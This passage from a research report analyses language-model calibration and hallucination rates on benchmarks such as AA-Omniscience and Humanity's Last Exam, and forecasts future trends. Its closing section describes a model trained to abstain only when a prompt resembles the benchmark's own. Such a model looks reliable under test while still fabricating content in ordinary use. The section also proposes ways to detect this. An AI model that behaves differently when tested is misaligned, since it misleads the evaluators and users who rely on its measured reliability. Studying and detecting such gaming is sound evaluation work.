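| Cacioli | GPT-5.4 nano, mini and full | 80%, 88%, 92% | 0.57, 0.63, 0.65 |
| Cacioli | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 93%, 94% | 0.72, 0.62 |
| Cacioli | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 94%, 93% | 0.58, 0.56 |
| Nazzal | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 | 71%, 94% | 0.64, 0.92 |
| Nazzal | GPT-4.1 nano, mini | 94%, 96% | 0.87, 0.79 |

Six of the ten series rise, one is flat and three fall. In series with three sizes, most of the gain comes from the first step up. Gemma 3 gained 0.13 between 1 and 12 billion parameters but less than 0.02 between 12 and 27 billion. Very small models seem to rank their answers poorly, and the benefit of size then levels off. The smallest Gemma may also have had trouble following the instructions about keeping and betting. Developers don't disclose the sizes of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so their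 order is based on their names and prices.

The trend also depends on the questions. In *Know When You're Wrong*, AUROC was about 0.04 lower for the larger model in both families on yes-or-no reading questions and on sorting news stories by topic. On two commonsense tests it was 0.04 to 0.11 higher, again in both families. The averages depend on which tests the researchers included.

Brief fine-tuning improved AUROC more than greater size did. Fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on examples that included judgements of its own answers raised its average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while the untuned 30-billion-parameter model reached 0.810.

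### Predicting success before trying

A model could avoid failed attempts if it could predict them. Yang and colleagues call this capability self-assessment. Their models read each problem and either attempted it or delegated it to a stronger system. The decision relied on the question alone, as did P(IK)'s predictions of success in 2022. To determine which choice was right, the researchers had each model try every problem five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question as solvable if at least three did.

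They scored the choices with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". If a model can solve 82% of the problems and always chooses to solve, its F1 scores are 0.90 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", for an average of 0.45. The table shows the scores before and after training in self-assessment.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Science, before | Science, after |
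|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Before training, the Qwen models did little better than a model that attempts everything, and an eightfold increase in size made no difference. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, raised the scores at every size and left the models' ability to solve problems almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the labels alone was much riskier, leaving the smallest Qwen with about a tenth of its original ability in mathematics.

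After training, the larger Qwen models had slightly lower macro F1 than the smaller ones. This may be because there were fewer problems they couldn't solve, which makes a high F1 for "delegate" harder to reach. Macro F1, like AURC, depends partly on accuracy.

For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the trained choice (0.80) did slightly better than checking whether five finished answers agreed (0.78), and it needed only about 150 tokens per problem. It also clearly beat a separate probe that read the model's activations before the model answered. Zhang and colleagues found that an outside score can match abstention training once there are answers to examine. Training the model itself seems to help more when predicting success from the question alone.

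### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, presents Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models give an answer and a percentage confidence. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists accuracy and calibration error. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each confidence bin, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. In the first section's example, gaps of 12 and 30 points give an ECE of 21 and a root-mean-square error of 23.

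A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus this calibration error, and the last column below gives that limit. The August 2025 figures also appear in an older copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Listed by | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 4.1% | 84 | 88% |
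| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second-ranked model | November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Top-ranked model | November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

Between GPT-4o and the top-ranked model of November 2026, accuracy rose by 52 points and calibration error fell by 50, as one would expect if average stated confidence had stayed near 90%. In other models, stated confidence did fall. The second-ranked model's average can't have exceeded 67%, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's may have been as high as 97% at almost the same accuracy.

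Such differences already existed in August 2025, when two models with accuracies of 21.6% and 20.3% had calibration errors of 72 and 34. At similar accuracy, the choice of model has affected calibration error almost as much as nearly two years of progress.

The creators' choice of questions exaggerates the improvement. They accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it, or did no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. This guaranteed that those models would look overconfident, as similar selection did on SimpleQA, but later models had no part in the selection. The leaderboard also gives no AUROC, so it can't show whether any of these models ranks its right answers above its wrong ones.

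### What a clean test needs

A clean test would compare models that differ only in size, with the same pretraining text and post-training. It would measure confidence the same way in every model, preferably using several methods, since stated percentages and signs of doubt gave different trends. Behavioural tests such as AbstentionBench can't replace it because they measure whether a model declines to answer, not how its confidence ranks its answers.

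Researchers should compare how well models' confidence ranks their answers using AUROC, or selective risk at the same coverage for every model. The questions also have to be equally difficult for each model, because selective risk falls when a model makes fewer errors, even if its ranking is no better, and AUROC shifts as the easy errors disappear. Researchers could have every model attempt each question many times, then select questions that each model gets right 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, with the same number at each rate for every model. Telling likely successes from likely failures would then be equally difficult for every model, even though the questions would differ.

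The test also has to be large. By a standard formula, distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.83 requires about 900 right and 900 wrong answers from each model, if the models answer separate questions. *Know When You're Wrong* comes closest to this design. It covers two model families and seven tests, and uses one way of obtaining confidence for each kind of task. But it didn't match the difficulty of the questions, and its two Qwen models differ in architecture as well as size, because the larger one uses only some of its parameters for each token.

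## Hallucination rates at the frontier and what they forecast

Outsiders can't cleanly test how size affects guessing in the most capable models, because developers rarely disclose how large those models are. The best public record of how often they guess comes from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 and has run on new models since. Its use for forecasting is limited because it records whether a model gets each question right, gets it wrong or declines to answer, but not how confident the model is.

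### A test that invites models to decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 drew the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

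Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt asks for just the answer, and adds that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. The prompts in Zhou and colleagues' *Nature* study gave no such invitation, so guessing is harder to excuse here. Another model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For coal coke, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partly correct. The main measures are

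score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The score is the one Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA, with a penalty of 1 for each error. A program that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25, for a rate of 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 25 errors, but its rate is now 25/35, or 71%.

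### November 2025: accuracy followed size and the hallucination rate didn't

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose 51% hallucination rate put its score above those of larger models in the Kimi K2 family.

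Later models differ even more. The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. They come from different developers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

The table gives results for five proprietary models. The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The last two columns are calculated from the others and ignore partly correct answers, which are probably only a few percent of the total.

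| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 38% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 67% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 94% | 44% |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the five and GPT-5 one of the highest, yet their selective risk, the share of the answers they gave that were wrong, was about equal, so a user who reads only the answers would find Haiku no safer. Haiku has much less knowledge, though, so it may have had to abstain on the right questions just to keep its selective risk down to 58%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest selective risk despite the highest hallucination rate, because it answered many more questions correctly.

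### September 2026: Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra

By late September 2026, two leading models had reached nearly the same score with very different accuracy and hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, the lowest of any model near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%.

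| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right, share of all questions | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 7.5% | 18.9% |
| Coverage | 57.5% | 81.9% |
| Selective risk | 13% | 23% |
| Published score | 42 | 43 |

Astra's lead of one point is too small to mean anything, and it depends on treating an error as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. With a penalty of *p* for each error, Argon scores 50 − 7.5*p* and Astra scores 63 − 18.9*p*. The two are equal when

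*p* = (63 − 50) / (18.9 − 7.5) ≈ 1.14.

Argon scores higher than Astra when the penalty is above 1.14, though rounding in the published figures means the true threshold could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.3. Under the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a penalty of 1.14 corresponds to answering only when the chance of being right is above 53%. At a penalty of 3, Argon scores 27.5 and Astra about 6. At a penalty of 9, both score lower than a program that declines every question.

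Someone playing a quiz should therefore prefer Astra, and a pharmacist should prefer Argon, if each has to use the models as they come.

### Which model is better at spotting its errors

Argon's answers are wrong less often, but it also answers fewer questions, and almost any model can lower its risk that way. A fair comparison needs equal coverage, as with the trained models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

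To lower the share of questions Astra answers to 57.5%, the same as Argon's, OpenAI would have to withhold Astra's answers to 24.4% of all questions. If it chose those answers at random, 23% of them would be errors, and Astra's risk would stay at 23%. If it withheld the least confident answers instead, 47% of them would have to be errors for Astra's risk to match Argon's 13%.

To match Argon at equal coverage, Astra's confidence would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.78, assuming confidence in each group follows a bell curve of the same width. Published values on factual questions run from 0.70 to 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues, so Astra might beat Argon or fall well short. The separation is probably harder here than in most of those studies, because Astra has already declined some of the questions it was least sure of.

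The published results also leave unclear how well Argon chose which questions to decline. It declined 42.5% of them. If it would have answered 3% of all questions correctly within that group, declining avoided wrong answers on the other 39.5%, which is excellent selection. If it would have answered 15% correctly, declining avoided wrong answers on only 27.5%, which is much less impressive.

Telling both models to guess on every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would show how many correct answers Argon misses by abstaining. Recording the model's confidence in each guess would then show which model more reliably gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

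### Where the fall in errors came from

OpenAI's models gave far fewer wrong answers in September 2026 than in November 2025. Ignoring partly correct answers doesn't matter here, because the share of questions a model gets wrong is exactly

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

For GPT-5 that is 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, and for Astra it is 0.37 × 0.51, or about 19%. Astra's figure is 30 points lower because it both answers more questions correctly and declines a larger share of the rest.

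How much higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate each contributed depends on which change is counted first. Raising accuracy from 39% to 63% while the hallucination rate stays at 81% cuts errors by about 19 percentage points, and then lowering the rate to 51% cuts them by another 11. In the opposite order, the lower rate cuts errors by 18 points and the higher accuracy cuts them by 12. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for between 40% and 64% of the improvement.

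Google's models, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers only because they declined more often. Wrong answers fell from about 41% for Gemini 3 Pro to 7.5% for Argon, although Argon's accuracy was 3 points lower.

As with Humanity's Last Exam, the choice of questions probably inflates OpenAI's gain in accuracy, because Jackson and colleagues checked that the questions were hard for the leading models of 2025.

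In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced the model that grades the answers, and reported that this had little effect on its overall index. The hallucination rate may be more sensitive to the change. The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the same model at 63.6% in September. Whatever the cause, a difference of less than about ten points between results from different months deserves little weight.

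### Version 1.1 starts a new series

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed the questions that models had mastered and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores aren't directly comparable with those on version 1. For example, Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on version 1 and is 4% on version 1.1. On a shared chart, that drop would look like progress, though the model is presumably the same.

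On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, and Carbon has the second lowest, at 11%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

These figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, for a selective risk of about 7%. Fable 5.1 gets 22% wrong, for a risk of about 24%. Carbon does better at any penalty above roughly 0.5, meaning whenever a user minds an error more than about half as much as they value a right answer. But coverage is about 63% for Carbon and 90% for Fable, so these results can't show which one ranks its answers better either.

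Argon's score isn't in the top three, so its accuracy can't be above about 49%. It makes very few errors, but it abstains too often to lead when the penalty for an error is 1.

### Forecasting from size

Forecasting from model size alone means assuming that larger models will keep learning more facts, that developers will leave the rest of the training roughly as it is, and that the questions won't change. Under those assumptions, accuracy should keep rising while the hallucination rate shows no trend.

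Users would still benefit if accuracy rose while the hallucination rate stayed the same. If a successor to Astra reached 80% accuracy on version 1 with the same 51% hallucination rate, wrong answers would fall from 19% to 10% of all questions, and selective risk would fall from 23% to 11%.

The assumption about the questions is the weakest of these. Artificial Analysis has removed questions that models had mastered, and users ask better models harder questions. If questions get harder as fast as models improve, a flat hallucination rate means a flat error rate.

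The clean test outlined in the previous section could refute this forecast by showing that larger models have consistently lower risk at the same coverage. The hallucination rate alone couldn't refute it, because that rate can rise or fall as a model learns.

### Forecasting from release date

Extending a line through successive releases assumes only that the rate will keep changing at the same pace, whatever the cause. The table shows hallucination rates on version 1 for three developers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a 38-point drop from Gemini 3 Pro, which gives the 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.5 figure is from the arrowtsx.dev post.

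| Developer | November 2025 | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% | Gemini 4 Argon, 15% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 81% | GPT-5.5, 86% | GPT-6 Astra, 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus, 48% | Claude Fable 5, 55% | Claude Fable 5.1, 73% |

Extending a straight line from GPT-5's hallucination rate through Astra's gives zero in early 2028, while the same method applied to Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1 gives 100% in the summer of 2027. Anthropic's row mixes two product lines, but the rate doesn't fall steadily among its Opus models either. The arrowtsx.dev post gives 36% for Opus 4.8, and The Decoder reports that the rate rose to 50% with Opus 5, which answers more often when uncertain.

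So newer models do not always have lower hallucination rates. Release date predicts the score better than it predicts the hallucination rate, since the score rose for all three developers. The score can also stay level while a model's behaviour changes. Fable 5.1 got about 2% more of the questions right than Fable 5 and about 2% more of them wrong, and Artificial Analysis found their scores level.

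A narrower version of this forecast, that each developer's own trend will continue, is still open. It would be wrong about Google if the company's next few models had hallucination rates well above Argon's, and wrong about Anthropic if its next models declined to answer more often.

### Forecasting from the training target

The remaining approach is to ask what each developer trains its models to do. It assumes that post-training can change how often a model declines to answer without greatly changing what it knows, which the TruthRL experiments support. It also assumes that a developer's training target is stable enough to carry over from one model to the next.

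This fits the observed hallucination rates better than model size or release date does. It allows for very different rates in two models of similar ability and for sudden changes between releases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's, while its accuracy was only about 2 points higher. Greater knowledge can't explain such a large drop. A better signal of uncertainty might, but the results don't distinguish that from a greater tendency to decline questions.

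Developers say little about their targets. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on model training. The section headings in its first ninety pages cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and none mentions hallucination or abstention. If outsiders infer the target from the hallucination rate and then use it to explain that rate, no result can prove the explanation wrong. They can use the target to forecast the rate only if they know the target beforehand.

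The public rankings that Kalai and colleagues criticised for rewarding guesses have begun to change, which improves developers' incentives somewhat. In Artificial Analysis' current overall index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, answering one more question raises its index score only if the answer has more than about a 58% chance of being right. If developers care about this index, more of them will probably follow Google.

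Two observations would count heavily against the training target as the main cause. The first is that a developer announces training for abstention, then releases a model with similar accuracy and an unchanged hallucination rate. The second is that models with the same post-training have widely different rates that vary with model size. If all developers gradually converged on low rates, that would be harder to interpret, because it could come from a general improvement or from every developer optimizing for the same index.

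The most defensible forecast for 2027 is therefore that accuracy on a fixed set of questions should keep rising, while hallucination rates should stay far apart between developers and change abruptly when a developer changes what it trains for. This forecast would be wrong if the leading developers' rates on version 1.1 came within about ten points of each other without any such change in training.

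### When the test becomes the target

All of these forecasts assume that a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience reflects how a model behaves elsewhere. Once the rate affects a public ranking, developers have a reason to lower it, whether or not the model improves elsewhere.

The index can even give a model a slightly higher score for declining a question it could have answered correctly, though a correct answer should never lower a score. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines 10, which is close to Fable 5.1's result. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%, and the two components add 8.36 points to its index. If it correctly answered one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 22/31, or 71%, and the two components would add only 8.35 points.

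Jackson and colleagues published the full prompt used in AA-Omniscience, so a developer could also train a model to decline whenever a prompt resembles it. In Moon's experiments, a single added line made small models decline most questions. A model trained this way could have a very low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and still invent a reference in the middle of a long report.

Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares models' scores on the private and public ones. When version 1.1 launched, the average difference across 86 models was 0.2 points. A larger gap later would suggest that models had memorised the public questions. But this comparison can't detect whether models have learned to decline questions when they see this particular prompt, because both sets use the same one.

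Detecting that habit requires changing the prompt or the task. Testers could remove the sentence about admitting ignorance, put the same questions into ordinary conversations, or ask for a page of text that depends on the same facts. They could also mix in questions like those in AbstentionBench, where the question itself is flawed. If Argon's rate stayed low under all these conditions, Google would have changed how the model handles uncertainty in general. If the rate jumped back towards Gemini 3 Pro's 88% without the sentence about admitting ignorance, the low rate would mostly be due to that sentence.
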